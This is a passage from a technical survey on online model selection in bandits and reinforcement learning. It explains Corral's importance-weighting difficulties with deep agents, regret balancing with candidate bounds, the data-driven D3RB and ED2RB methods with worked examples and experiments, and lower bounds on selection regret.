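These papers prove neither a regret bound nor stability for agents such as SAC, and there are good reasons to doubt that a deep agent would be stable. Suppose the selector picks an agent with probability 0.02, the share of actions that each unchosen agent takes in AVTD. Importance weighting then multiplies the agent's rewards by 50 whenever it is picked. On a task with a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the true value is 100, but the weighted rewards would train the critic towards 5,000. TD errors would be 50 times as large, and squared TD errors 2,500 times as large. If the weight of SAC's entropy bonus is fixed, the bonus would become negligible relative to the rewards, and the agent would explore less.

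The scale of the rewards would also keep changing. If the agent's probability had been 0.5 earlier in the run, its replay buffer would contain the same reward as 2 in some transitions and 50 in others. In a bandit problem, the zeros from rounds in which the algorithm wasn't chosen bring the average back to the right value. A deep agent can't use zeros in the same way, because it visited no states in the episodes that other agents played and so has no transitions to assign them to, which leaves its weighted rewards too large.

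Importance weighting would also change the regularisers that the selector is supposed to compare. If the squared TD errors become 2,500 times as large and the weight decay coefficient stays the same, the penalty's influence relative to the errors falls by a factor of 2,500. An agent with weight decay would therefore become almost unregularised when its selection probability was low, and the selector would be evaluating a different agent from the one the engineer specified.

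Restarts are another difficulty. A learner that needs to know the range of its losses in advance must start again each time Corral raises its threshold, which can happen up to nine times in 1,000 episodes. Restarting a deep agent discards its networks. Periodic resets show that an agent can recover quickly if it keeps its replay buffer, but here the old rewards in the buffer would be on the wrong scale.

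The version with ordinary rewards avoids the problems of scale, so it is more plausible for deep agents. However, its wrapper would have to save every past policy and spend half of the episodes replaying them. The replays would also obscure a slow-starting agent's late improvement in the selector's feedback, because they include the agent's early, poor policies.

Neither version covers a shared replay buffer. Agarwal and colleagues allow one form of sharing, in which all learners that propose the same decision can receive its loss, divided by their combined probability. This helps when there are few possible decisions, but agents with continuous actions will practically never propose the same one. Pacchiano and colleagues' analysis requires a learner to stay the same until the selector picks it again, whereas AVTD updates all five agents at every step.

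## Regret balancing with bounds supplied in advance

Corral needs importance weights, and its regret bound depends on a learning rate that nobody can tune without knowing the best learner's regret. Regret balancing needs neither the weights nor the learning rate. The selector passes ordinary rewards to unmodified learners and chooses among them by comparing their regrets, but the user must supply regret bounds before the run.

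### Keeping the regrets equal

In *Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pacchiano and Phan (2020) proposed the basic rule of playing the learner with the smallest regret so far. A learner can have a small regret because it plays well or because it has hardly played, so the rule both exploits good learners and explores neglected ones. The regrets of the M learners stay about equal, so the total regret is about M times that of any one learner, including the best.

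In the slow-starter example from the discussion of Corral, A always lost 0.4, while B lost 0.8 on each of its first 500 plays and 0.1 afterwards. If 0.1 is the lowest possible loss, A's regret grows by 0.3 on every play, while B's grows by 0.7 per play for 500 plays and then stays at 350. A selector that was given these regrets and kept them balanced would play A about 1,170 times during B's 500 bad plays, and then play only B. Its total loss over 10,000 rounds would be about 1,700, compared with 1,350 for B alone and 4,050 under EXP3.

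In practice, the selector can't see the regrets because it doesn't know v*, the expected reward of the best policy. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues assume instead that the user knows a function U(n) that bounds the best learner's regret after n plays. For each learner, the selector adds U(n)/n to the average reward, and the largest of these sums, b, stands in for v*. A learner's estimated regret is n × b minus its total reward. Here is an example with rewards between 0 and 1 and U(n) = 2√n:

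| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Plays | 100 | 400 |
| Total reward | 60 | 320 |
| Average reward + U(n)/n | 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Estimated regret, with b = 0.9 | 90 − 60 = 30 | 360 − 320 = 40 |

The selector plays A next, although B has earned more per play. If A keeps earning 0.6, its estimated regret passes B's after 34 more plays, and the selector returns to B.

The best learner's average falls short of v* by at most U(n)/n, so b is at least v*. This means that no learner's true regret exceeds its estimated regret. The selector plays the learner with the smallest estimated regret, which is at most the estimate for the learner that set b. That learner's estimate equals U at its number of plays (2√400 = 40 for B). No learner's regret can therefore grow much beyond U(T), and the total regret is at most M × U(T).

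The same proof covers reinforcement learning if each round is an episode and v* stays fixed. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tried the method with three reinforcement learning algorithms on River Swim, a small task that requires persistent exploration. The selector adapted to the best of the three.

### A candidate bound for every learner

A single function U is awkward when the learners differ, because the user has to bound the regret of the best learner without knowing which one it is. *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues, 2020) instead gives each learner i its own candidate regret bound Rᵢ(n), which may be false. A learner is well specified if its regret stays within its bound throughout the run, and misspecified otherwise. In each round, the selector plays the learner with the smallest Rᵢ(nᵢ), where nᵢ is the number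 of times learner i has been played so far.

Suppose learner A's regret bound after n plays is √n and learner B's is 3√n. After 1,000 rounds, the selector has played A 900 times and B 100 times, because √900 and 3√100 are both 30. With bounds of the form d√n, a learner's share of the plays is proportional to 1/d², so B is played a ninth as often as A.

If both bounds hold, the total regret is at most 60. Playing A alone would have guaranteed a regret of at most √1,000, or about 32. Balancing is useful only because A's bound may be false, but the rule so far can't react if it is, since it uses the bounds and not the rewards. If A loses 0.3 on every play, its regret after 900 plays will be 270, although its bound is 30.

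### Testing a bound against the rewards

To catch false bounds, Pacchiano and colleagues add a misspecification test. A learner's regret per play is the difference between v* and its average expected reward. Its observed average reward, aᵢ, differs from the expected one by some noise, which stays within a margin

mᵢ = c√(ln(M ln nᵢ/δ)/nᵢ)

for all learners and rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here nᵢ is the learner's number of plays and c is a constant. Two inequalities follow:

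- Regret cannot be negative, so every learner j gives a lower limit on the best policy's value: v* ≥ aⱼ − mⱼ.
- If learner i's candidate bound holds, its regret per play is at most Rᵢ(nᵢ)/nᵢ, which gives an upper limit: v* ≤ aᵢ + Rᵢ(nᵢ)/nᵢ + mᵢ.

If learner i's upper limit is below some other learner's lower limit, the two inequalities contradict each other. The lower limit doesn't depend on any candidate bound, so learner i's bound must be false, and the selector permanently eliminates learner i. With probability at least 1 − δ, the selector never eliminates a well-specified learner.

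In the example, A earns 0.5 per play, B earns 0.8, which is the most any policy can earn, and the margin is 1/√n. After 310 rounds, A has 279 plays and B has 31. A's upper limit is 0.5 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.62, and B's lower limit is 0.8 − 0.18, also 0.62. The limits cross at about this point, and the selector plays only B from then on. The reward lost by playing A is about 84, compared with 270 over the full run without the test.

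The theory requires much wider margins. Liu, Attias and Roy (2024), in *Causal Bandits*, set c to 3 for two learners with rewards between 0 and 1. If each learner has run 500 episodes and δ is 5%, the margin is about 0.32, so the test can remove a learner only if the two averages differ by more than 0.63. An engineer with 1,000 episodes would have to use narrower margins and give up the formal guarantee.

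### Why the total regret stays small

The regret proof compares every learner with the best well-specified one, marked here with a star. Leaving out the noise, it has four steps:

1. Each candidate bound rises by at most 1 per play, and the selector always plays the learner with the smallest. The bounds of all remaining learners therefore stay within 1 of each other.
2. Each well-specified learner's regret is within its own bound, so it is at most about R⋆(n⋆).
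3. A misspecified learner i that has passed the test can lose at most R⋆(n⋆)/n⋆ + Rᵢ(nᵢ)/nᵢ per play. Multiplying by nᵢ and using step 1 gives a regret of at most about (nᵢ/n⋆ + 1) × R⋆(n⋆).
4. Because the bounds are balanced, nᵢ/n⋆ is about (d⋆/dᵢ)² when the bounds have the form d√n.

Step 3 shows the danger of a bound that is too low. A's low bound gives it many plays and leaves B with too few for the test to detect that A's bound is wrong. If B is the well-specified learner, it may be losing 0.3 per play after 100 plays without violating its bound. A can then lose up to 0.33 per play without failing the test, or about 300 over 900 plays.

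If K of the M learners are misspecified and every d is at least 1, the total regret is of order

(M + √K × d⋆) × d⋆√T

ignoring logarithms. When all the bounds hold, this is just M times the best one. Otherwise it contains d⋆²√T, as Corral's bound does without tuning, but there is no learning rate to choose and no need to store old policies. Pacchiano and colleagues prove a better bound for the case in which every misspecified learner loses at least a fixed amount per play. The test then removes these learners early, and the extra factors of d⋆ appear only in a term that hardly grows with T.

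The guarantee is still weak for short runs because the noise adds another term, 5c × d⋆√(KT ln(M ln T/δ)). With five learners, four of them misspecified, d⋆ = 1 and δ = 5%, the full bound for 1,000 episodes is about 1,100 even if c is only 1, while the regret can't exceed 1,000.

### Dynamic balancing

Cutkosky, Dann and colleagues (2021) developed the method further in *Dynamic Balancing for Model Selection in Bandits and RL*. Their selector keeps the earlier worst-case bounds and has much smaller regret when some learners' regret far exceeds their candidate bounds. It also extends to problems in which an adversary chooses the information the learner sees before acting.

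Liu and colleagues describe a version for two learners. It repeats the test in every round, and a learner that fails sits out only for as long as it keeps failing. Such a learner collects no new rewards, but it can return if the other learner's average falls. The user also chooses a positive number Zᵢ for each learner. A larger Zᵢ makes the selector play learner i less often and subtracts more from its average reward before the test. For any well-specified learner, the total regret is at most

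that learner's own regret during the run + C × (√ln(ln T/δ) + Z⋆d⋆ + dᵢ/Zᵢ) × √T

where i is the other learner and C is a constant. The table applies this to the coefficients used earlier for Corral, d = 2 and d = 20. It sets C to 1, leaves out the first term in the brackets, and fixes Z at 1 for the faster learner.

| Z for the slower learner | Total if the faster learner's bound holds | Total if only the slower learner's bound holds |
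|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24√T | 42√T |
| 10 | 6√T | 222√T |

As with Corral's learning rate, a setting that favours the faster learner leads to high regret if only the slower one can find the best policy. Liu and colleagues prove that, in one class of bandit problems, no selector can improve on this trade-off by more than logarithmic factors.

In those problems, one learner exploits a causal structure that may be absent, and the other ignores it. An earlier selector played the first learner until a test failed, then switched permanently to the second. Its worst-case regret was of order T^(3/4), whereas dynamic balancing achieves √T. Liu and colleagues suggest that alternating between the learners explains the improvement, because the earlier selector could run the wrong learner for a long time before switching.

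### A theorem for reinforcement learning

Lee, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Online Model Selection for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, use a similar test to choose among L reinforcement learning algorithms. Each episode has H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and the selector picks one algorithm per episode. Each algorithm has its own class of models, such as linear functions of a particular set of features. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

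- Every algorithm has a known regret coefficient dᵢ. If its class can represent the environment exactly, its regret after t episodes is at most dᵢ√t with high probability.
- At least one of the classes can represent the environment exactly.

The goal is to do nearly as well as the algorithm with the smallest coefficient among those with an adequate class. An algorithm whose class is too simple may confuse different states, so its performance can look good under its own model even though its policy is poor. The selector therefore has to keep trying more complex algorithms. Lee and colleagues' method, Explore-Commit-Eliminate, works as follows:

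1. The algorithm with the smallest coefficient starts as the candidate.
2. In episode t, the selector runs a random algorithm from the more complex ones with probability 1/t^(1/3). Otherwise, it runs the candidate.
3. If a more complex algorithm's average return exceeds the candidate's by more than the candidate's regret bound and the noise allow, the selector drops the candidate for good and moves to the next algorithm in order of coefficient.

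With high probability, the regret is at most of order

HL × T^(2/3) + d⋆ × k^(1/3) × √L × T^(2/3)

ignoring logarithms and terms that don't depend on T or d⋆. Here k is the position of the best adequate algorithm in the order, counting from the simplest.

The exponent 2/3 comes from the exploration. Over T episodes, the selector makes about 1.5 × T^(2/3) random picks, so each more complex algorithm gets only on the order of T^(2/3)/L episodes. After so few episodes, the best adequate algorithm may still lose about d⋆√L/T^(1/3) per episode, and a candidate that loses slightly more can pass the test. Over T episodes, this loss adds up to about d⋆√L × T^(2/3). For example, in a run of 1,000 episodes with five algorithms, about 150 episodes are exploratory. If the selector never rejects the first candidate, each of the four more complex algorithms gets about 37 of them.

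Lee and colleagues apply the theorem to LSVI-UCB, an algorithm for environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in q known features. Its regret is of order √(q³H⁴T), so using 40 features when 10 would do multiplies its bound by 8. If the selector can choose among sets of 5, 10 and 40 features, and 10 is the smallest adequate number, the second term of the selector's bound is about 2.2 × T^(1/6) times the bound for 10 features alone. That factor is 22 over a million episodes, so on worst-case guarantees alone it would be better to use all 40 features from the start.

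The guarantee improves if the simpler algorithms' best policies fall short by a fixed gap. If the exploration probability is 1/√t and each algorithm is guaranteed to approach the best policy in its class, the regret grows as √T, plus a term that depends on the gaps but not on T. *Model Selection in Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximations* (Ghosh and Chowdhury, 2022) also assumes that the classes are clearly separated, and shows that for nested classes, selection adds only a term logarithmic in T to the regret.

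### Supplying a bound for a regularised agent

The candidate bound for LSVI-UCB comes from a theorem. Nobody has proved such a theorem for SAC with a dropout rate of 0.01, or even shown that its regret on a new task grows like √n. The user would therefore have to guess the bound, and guessing too high or too low can increase regret.

Suppose the best policy earns 1 per episode, and a good agent that starts slowly has regret of about 5√n after n episodes. After 100 episodes, the agent's average is 0.5, but its current policy already earns about 0.75 and is still improving. A second agent always earns 0.7. If the user has given the first agent the bound √n, its upper limit, ignoring noise, is 0.5 + 10/100 = 0.6. This is below 0.7, so the selector will have eliminated the better agent by this point. With the correct bound, 5√n, the upper limit would be 1 and the selector would keep the agent.

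A cautious user might therefore give five agents the same generous bound, 20√n. The selector would play them in turn, giving each 200 episodes in a run of 1,000. Even without noise, it can't eliminate an agent that earns 0.3 less than the best until 20/√n falls below 0.3, which takes more than 4,400 episodes with that agent. The run would end with all five agents still active, and the rewards would not have affected the selector's choices. If only one agent's bound is too high, that agent gets too few episodes, since multiplying its coefficient by 10 divides its episodes by 100 relative to the others.

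A bound can also hold in some runs but not others. Some runs of Bu and colleagues' plain SAC agents diverged, and a bound loose enough to hold for those runs would be far too loose for the rest.

The guarantee still holds when agents share a replay buffer, as they do in AVTD, if an agent's candidate bound holds while it shares data with the others. The proof uses only the regret that each agent incurs when it acts in the actual run, regardless of where its training data came from. However, the user would then need a bound for an agent trained partly on other agents' data, which is even harder to find than one for an agent trained alone. The guarantee would also no longer compare the selector with the agent's solo performance.

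One way to avoid guessing a bound is to run several copies of each learner, each with a different candidate bound. Six coefficients for each of five regularisers would make 30 learners, with an average of about 33 episodes each in a run of 1,000. Pacchiano and colleagues (2023) report that this approach performs poorly because it creates so many learners. They also object that, until the selector removes a learner, the selector's choices depend only on bounds fixed in advance, not on how well the learners perform. Their own algorithms, D3RB and ED2RB, estimate the regret coefficients from the rewards during the run.

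## D3RB and ED2RB: regret balancing with bounds estimated from rewards

Pacchiano and colleagues introduced D3RB (doubling data-driven regret balancing) and ED2RB (estimating data-driven regret balancing) in a 2023 paper. Both start every learner with the same small regret bound and raise a learner's bound when the rewards contradict it. As in earlier forms of regret balancing, the selector plays the learner with the smallest bound and passes it the ordinary reward. The user supplies only a minimum regret coefficient d_min and a failure probability δ, not candidate bounds.

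### Regret coefficients measured during a run

So far, a learner's regret coefficient d has been a fixed number. Pacchiano and colleagues instead calculate it from the regret that the learner has incurred after n plays in the current run:

d(n) = max(d_min, regret after n plays / √n)

This coefficient can fall. Suppose a learner loses 1 on each of its first 25 plays and nothing afterwards, and d_min is 1. Its coefficient is 25/√25 = 5 after 25 plays, 2.5 after 100 and 1.25 after 400. From 625 plays on, it stays at the minimum of 1. The monotonic regret coefficient, d̄(n), is the largest value that d has reached so far. For this learner, it stays at 5 from the 25th play on.

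Both coefficients describe realised regret, so they differ between runs of the same algorithm. A selector that competes with the best realised regret can do better on average than any of its learners. For example, a learner might settle on the best action in half of its runs and on an action that loses 0.5 per round in the other half. Over 1,000 rounds its regret is 0 or 500, or 250 on average. If a selector runs two independent copies of this learner, both find the best action in a quarter of runs, only one does in half, and neither does in a quarter. If identifying the better copy in the mixed case adds 50 to the regret, the selector's average regret is 0.5 × 50 + 0.25 × 500 = 150.

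Pacchiano and colleagues observed this effect on a bandit problem with five actions and very noisy rewards. The two base learners were copies of UCB with slightly different exploration bonuses. Both had highly variable regret, and ED2RB's average regret was lower than either learner's. Deep agents could also benefit. If five copies of plain SAC diverged independently, each at the rate Bu and colleagues observed, all five would diverge in only about 4% of cases.

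### D3RB: doubling a bound that fails

D3RB keeps an estimated coefficient d̂ᵢ and a potential for each learner i. The potential, d̂ᵢ√nᵢ, is the regret bound that the selector currently attributes to the learner. All estimates and potentials start at d_min. Each round has four steps:

1. D3RB plays the learner with the smallest potential and passes the reward to that learner only.
2. It updates the learner's number of plays nᵢ, average reward aᵢ and noise margin mᵢ.
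3. It applies the misspecification test from the previous section. The learner fails if aᵢ + d̂ᵢ/√nᵢ + mᵢ is below the highest value of aⱼ − mⱼ among all learners.
4. If the learner fails, D3RB doubles d̂ᵢ. It then sets the potential to d̂ᵢ√nᵢ.

The 2020 method of Pacchiano and colleagues eliminates a learner that fails. In D3RB, a failure means only that the learner's estimate is too low, so the algorithm keeps the learner and doubles its estimate. This divides the learner's share of the plays by about four relative to the others.

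The table follows six rounds with two learners. A always earns 0.1, B always earns 0.9, and d_min is 1. The full margin would be too wide for such a short run, so the example uses 0.1/√nᵢ instead. Ties go to the learner with fewer plays, or to A if both have been played equally often. The upper limit is the left-hand side of the test.

| Round | Learner | Its plays | Upper limit | Highest lower limit | Test | d̂ | New potential |
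|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1.20 | 0.00 | pass | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 2.00 | 0.80 | pass | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | A | 2 | 0.88 | 0.80 | pass | 1 | 1.41 |
| 4 | B | 2 | 1.68 | 0.83 | pass | 1 | 1.41 |
| 5 | A | 3 | 0.74 | 0.83 | fail | 2 | 3.46 |
| 6 | B | 3 | 1.54 | 0.84 | pass | 1 | 1.73 |

In round 5, A's upper limit is 0.1 + 1/√3 + 0.1/√3 = 0.74. B's rewards have already shown that some policy earns at least 0.83, so A's estimate doubles to 2 and its potential becomes 2√3 = 3.46. B's potential is √n, so B acts until it has had 12 plays, and then A gets another turn. A fails again on its 8th and 27th plays, and each failure makes its next wait longer. After 1,000 rounds, A has acted 27 times and B 973 times. If 0.9 is the most that any policy can earn, the total regret is about 22, compared with 400 if the two had taken turns.

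### ED2RB: estimating the coefficient directly

Doubling gives only a rough estimate, and D3RB never lowers it. ED2RB replaces the test with a direct estimate, which it recalculates whenever learner i acts:

d̂ᵢ = max(d_min, √nᵢ × [highest aⱼ − mⱼ, minus aᵢ, minus mᵢ])

The expression in square brackets is a cautious estimate of how much the learner loses per play. Multiplying it by nᵢ would estimate the learner's total regret, so multiplying it by √nᵢ estimates the learner's regret coefficient. In round 5 of the example, A's new estimate is √3 × (0.83 − 0.10 − 0.06) = 1.16, and its true coefficient is 2.4/√3 = 1.39. ED2RB's estimate is therefore slightly too low, while D3RB's estimate of 2 is too high.

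ED2RB clips each learner's potential so that it never falls and at most doubles after one play. Without clipping, the potential would be d̂ᵢ√nᵢ, which can jump or fall sharply. If a learner's potential is 2 and d̂ᵢ√nᵢ becomes 10, the potential rises only to 4. If d̂ᵢ√nᵢ becomes 1.5, the potential stays at 2. An improving learner therefore keeps its current potential, and further plays don't raise it until d̂ᵢ√nᵢ exceeds it.

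In round 5, A's potential becomes 1.16 × √3 = 2.01. This is within the allowed range of 1.41 to 2.83, so clipping has no effect. B now acts until it has been played five times, instead of 12 under D3RB. Over 1,000 rounds, ED2RB plays A about 40 times and has regret 32. D3RB does slightly better here because its estimate for A happens to be high, but a high estimate would be harmful if A were a good learner with a slow start.

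### The two guarantees

Both theorems assume rewards between 0 and 1 and a d_min of at least 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, D3RB's regret after T rounds is at most of order

d̄⋆ × M√T + d̄⋆² × √(MT)

ignoring logarithms. Here d̄⋆ is the smallest monotonic coefficient among the M learners. The bound holds for every T at once, so the user doesn't have to choose the length of the run in advance, as with Corral's usual learning rate.

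ED2RB has the same bound with d⋆ in place of d̄⋆. This d⋆ is computed from the ordinary coefficients at the last round in which each of the M learners acted without its potential doubling. Each learner has a highest coefficient over these M rounds, and d⋆ is the smallest of those highest values. A learner's bad start therefore stops counting once every learner has had such a round since the recovery, but it can still count until then.

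The first term in the bound, dM√T, is the usual regret from keeping M learners' regrets balanced. The second term, d²√(MT), accounts for the case where the best learner gets too few plays. If the best learner's estimate is 10 and a worse learner's is still 1, the worse learner gets about 100 times as many plays, so the selector has little evidence of how much better the best learner can do.

Dividing the bound by d√T, the regret bound for the best learner alone, gives the price of selection:

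M + d√M

With five learners and d = 2, this factor is 5 + 2√5, or about 9.5. If a learner running alone had a regret of 63 over 1,000 episodes, the selector's bound would be about 600. The factor rises to 27 if d is 10. It also rises with the number of learners, so adding a regulariser to the set weakens the guarantee unless it lowers d. Copying five regularised agents with six candidate bounds each, as in the previous section, gives 30 learners and a factor of 41 when d is 2.

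These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which matter a great deal in short runs. For ED2RB, the last line of the proof bounds the regret by

[2√M × d⋆ + 2d⋆² + 6c × d⋆√ln(M ln T/δ)] × √(MT) + M log₂ T

Here c is the constant in the noise margin. For M = 5, d⋆ = 2, c = 1 and δ = 5%, the bound is about 3,400 after 1,000 episodes, although the regret can't exceed 1,000. The bound drops below T only after about 12,000 episodes. D3RB has larger constants, and its bound for the same case is about 6,500.

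The choice of d_min also matters. Pacchiano and colleagues give the general form of the bound, ignoring the number of learners, as (d⋆²/d_min + d_min)√T. If d⋆ is 10, the factor in brackets is 101 with d_min = 1 and 20 with d_min = 10. Knowing the best learner's coefficient would therefore remove the squared term, as it does when tuning Corral's learning rate. Here, though, the default of 1 is always available, and the rest of the bound depends on realised coefficients instead of the user's guesses. Regret balancing methods with candidate bounds match this only if the best learner's bound is accurate, and Pacchiano and colleagues point out that bounds from theory are usually too high by large constants.

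Stronger assumptions can also remove the squared term. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* proves a bound of order d × M√T + √(MT) on the average regret when the selector knows the probability distribution from which the environment is drawn. *ORSO* removes the term for D3RB if one learner always has at least as much total expected reward as any other after the same number of plays, and that learner's average expected reward keeps rising. D3RB then never doubles that learner's estimate, and every other learner gets at most one more play than it does. The resulting bound depends on the learner's coefficient at the end of the run, so a slow start has little effect on the bound, provided no other learner is ahead during it.

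### Why the bounds hold

The proof for D3RB compares an arbitrary learner i with the best learner, marked with a star. Leaving out the noise, it has five steps:

1. No estimate exceeds twice the learner's monotonic coefficient. Once d̂ᵢ is at least d̄ᵢ, the potential is a valid bound on the learner's regret, so its upper limit is at least v*, the value of the best policy. No learner's lower limit can exceed v*, so the test can't fail again. The last doubling must have started from an estimate below d̄ᵢ.
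2. All potentials stay within a factor of 3 of one another. One play multiplies a potential by at most 2√2, which happens when the estimate doubles on the second play. Since D3RB always plays the learner with the smallest potential, that learner can't end up more than three times as high as the rest.
3. Together, these facts limit how unevenly D3RB divides the plays. The ratio √(nᵢ/n⋆) is at most 3d̂⋆/d̂ᵢ, and therefore at most 6d̄⋆/d_min.
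4. A learner that passes the test has an average at most d̂ᵢ/√nᵢ below the best learner's. Its total regret is therefore at most nᵢ × d̄⋆/√n⋆ + d̂ᵢ√nᵢ. By step 3, the first part is at most 6d̄⋆²√nᵢ/d_min. The second part is learner i's potential, which is at most three times the best learner's potential and so at most 6d̄⋆√n⋆.
5. Adding up the regrets of all M learners gives the theorem. The sum of √nᵢ is at most √(MT), which produces the squared term, while the other part adds up to at most 6M × d̄⋆√T.

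Step 4 applies to the last round in which learner i acted and passed the test. Each later play of learner i ended in a doubling, and by step 1 there are at most 1 + log₂(d̄ᵢ/d_min) of these plays, so they add very little regret.

Learner A in the example illustrates the limit in step 1. After 27 plays, its estimated coefficient is 8, just under twice the true coefficient of 0.8 × √27 ≈ 4.2.

In ED2RB, clipping keeps the potentials within a factor of 2. The algorithm's estimates never exceed the learner's current coefficient, because the formula subtracts both noise margins and compares the learner's rewards with those of other learners, which can't exceed v* on average. The proof can therefore use current coefficients instead of their past maximum.

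### Experiments on bandit problems

Pacchiano and colleagues compared seven selectors on 18 synthetic tasks, with 100 repetitions each. In some tasks the learners were identical copies, in others they differed in how much they explored, and in the rest they differed in how many dimensions of the problem they took into account. D3RB and ED2RB used c = 1 and d_min = 1 throughout. Many of the tasks had Gaussian noise, so their rewards could fall outside the range that the theorems assume.

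The table gives the average total regret on the six main tasks. "UCB" and "Greedy" are selectors that treat each learner as an ordinary bandit arm. Greedy always plays the learner with the highest average reward. "Grid" is regret balancing with several copies of each learner, as described in the previous section.

| Task | D3RB | ED2RB | UCB | Greedy | Corral | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
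| Identical copies, five-armed bandit | 431 | 560 | 574 | 6,404 | 5,498 | 6,452 |
| Exploration, five-armed bandit | 1,608 | 1,413 | 918 | 2,505 | 2,807 | 3,452 |
| Exploration, linear bandit | 1,150 | 1,135 | 3,052 | 2,553 | 2,605 | 3,169 |
| Exploration, contextual linear bandit | 411 | 406 | 1,644 | 991 | 1,632 | 1,073 |
| Dimension, linear bandit | 1,733 | 1,556 | 3,932 | 3,385 | 3,166 | 4,223 |
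| Dimension, contextual linear bandit | 2,347 | 2,365 | 5,718 | 4,778 | 5,294 | 6,258 |

In the first task, D3RB chose among ten copies of a learner that always takes the action with the highest average reward so far. Such a learner can settle on a bad action after a few unlucky rewards and never leave it. D3RB found copies that had settled on the good action, which made an unreliable algorithm fairly reliable. Its average regret was 431 ± 182, compared with 574 ± 34 for UCB, where the margins are two standard errors, so its lead over UCB is uncertain. D3RB's wider margin also means that its regret varied much more between runs than UCB's.

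On the second task, the selector chose among four UCB learners with exploration bonuses of 0, 4, 6 and 20. UCB was clearly the best selector, with a regret of 918 against 1,413 for ED2RB, although it has no guarantee in this setting because the learners' average rewards change as they learn. UCB also did best on another exploration task with a four-armed bandit, but its regret was more than twice ED2RB's on all four linear tasks in the table.

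D3RB or ED2RB had the lowest average regret on 15 of the 18 tasks. Greedy narrowly won one of the other three, a linear bandit with learners of 10, 30, 50 and 100 dimensions. All seven selectors did badly there, with regret of about 4.7 to 4.9 per round when the best possible reward was 5. The base learners had hardly learned anything in 20,000 rounds, so no selector could have done well.

The comparison with Corral depends on Corral's learning rate, which was 1/√T in the table. On the task with identical copies, raising the rate to 10/√T reduced Corral's regret from 5,498 to 2,598, still six times D3RB's. On the four-armed bandit, the higher rate reduced it from 2,439 to 319, below D3RB's 811 and UCB's 547. On a five-dimensional linear bandit, Corral's regret with the higher rate was 4,369, against 8,237 for ED2RB. But the same rate made Corral worse on several other tasks, so a user would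 need to know which rate suits the task, whereas D3RB and ED2RB did well on most tasks without tuning.

### Applying the guarantees to regularised agents

D3RB and ED2RB remove the main obstacle to using regret balancing with deep agents, which is the need to prove or guess a regret bound for an agent such as SAC with dropout. Their theorems apply to whatever regret each agent turns out to have. To use them, the engineer has to treat each episode as a round and scale the returns to between 0 and 1. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* includes such a normalisation step in its version of ED2RB.

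As with candidate bounds, the guarantees can cover learners that share a replay buffer. Pacchiano and colleagues assume that a learner updates only when the selector picks it, but their proof doesn't need this assumption. A learner that also trains on other agents' data has a different realised coefficient. AVTD would still have no guarantee, but an engineer could keep its five agents and shared buffer and use ED2RB to select an agent for each episode based on the returns observed so far.

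The guarantee is useful only if some agent has low regret during the plays it gets. The slow-starter example from the discussion of Corral shows the problem. Learner A always earns a reward of 0.6, while B earns 0.2 on each of its first 500 plays and 0.9 afterwards.

ED2RB compares B with the highest average reward so far, A's 0.6, rather than with the 0.9 that B would eventually earn. Without noise, A's potential is √n_A and B's is 0.4n_B. Keeping these equal over 10,000 rounds gives B only about 247 plays, so it never reaches the 500 it needs. The total loss is about 4,100, slightly more than under EXP3, whereas a selector that knew the true regrets would lose about 1,700.

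This outcome doesn't contradict the theorem. B's coefficient after 247 plays is 0.7 × √247 = 11, and A's is about 30 by the end of the run. Even with B's smaller coefficient, the squared term is about 17,000, more than the largest possible regret over 10,000 rounds. If all five agents shared their data, B might improve while A was acting, and ED2RB would detect the improvement when it next selected B.

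## Lower bounds on what a selector must lose

The regret bounds for Corral, regret balancing, D3RB and ED2RB all contain a term of order d²√T, although the best learner's own regret would be only d√T. No selector can avoid this extra loss in every case. An algorithm that observes only the rewards of the options it plays must give up some reward to find out which is best, and theorists have proved lower bounds on how much.

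### The price of favouring one option

In the simplest case, each base learner always plays the same arm of a multi-armed bandit. The learner with the best arm would have no regret alone, so all of the selector's regret comes from the selection. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, asked what happens if the user wants especially low regret relative to one arm. Let Bᵢ be the algorithm's worst-case regret relative to arm i. Up to constant factors, Lattimore proves that

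Bᵢ ≥ the sum of T/Bⱼ over all other arms j

With two arms, this means B₁ × B₂ is at least T. Over 10,000 rounds, both regrets can be 100, or one can be 10 and the other 1,000. If the regret relative to one arm stays constant as T grows, the regret relative to the other grows linearly.

Suppose arm 1 earns 0.5 on average, and arm 2 earns either 0.5 − ε or 0.5 + ε. Because the rewards are noisy, it takes about 1/ε² plays of arm 2 to tell the two cases apart. If arm 2 is worse, each of these plays loses ε, for a total loss of about 1/ε. An algorithm that must lose no more than 10 when arm 2 is worse therefore cannot detect differences much smaller than 0.1. If arm 2 is better by about that much, the algorithm may keep playing arm 1 and lose about 0.1 per round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

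An algorithm loses far less if it sees every option's reward in every round. It can then have constant regret relative to one option and small regret relative to the rest. Similarly, Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, contrasts supervised learning, where choosing among models adds only a logarithmic factor, with settings where an algorithm sees only the rewards of its own actions and the overhead is polynomial.

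### The trade-off between simple and complex learners

Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, extended the question to learners that improve with data. In a contextual bandit, the algorithm receives some information, called the context, before it picks an action. A policy maps contexts to actions, and each learner searches one class of policies for the best one. The classes are nested, each containing all the smaller ones.

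The complexity of a class is the logarithm of the number of policies in it. With a fixed number of actions, a standard algorithm called EXP4 has regret of order √(complexity × T). Its regret coefficient d is therefore the square root of the complexity. Ideally, a selector would match this rate for the smallest class that contains the best policy, without knowing which class that is. Marinov and Zimmert prove that the best achievable regret is instead of order

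max(C, complexity/C) × √T

where C is a number that the user chooses before the run. Their upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors and the square root of the number of classes. That number need not be large, because a selector can skip classes until the number of policies has at least squared, which leaves only about log T of them.

The table applies the formula to two classes with complexities of 1 and 100.

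| | Best policy is in the simple class | Best policy is only in the complex class |
|---|---|---|
| The right learner alone | √T | 10√T |
| Selector with C = 1 | √T | 100√T |
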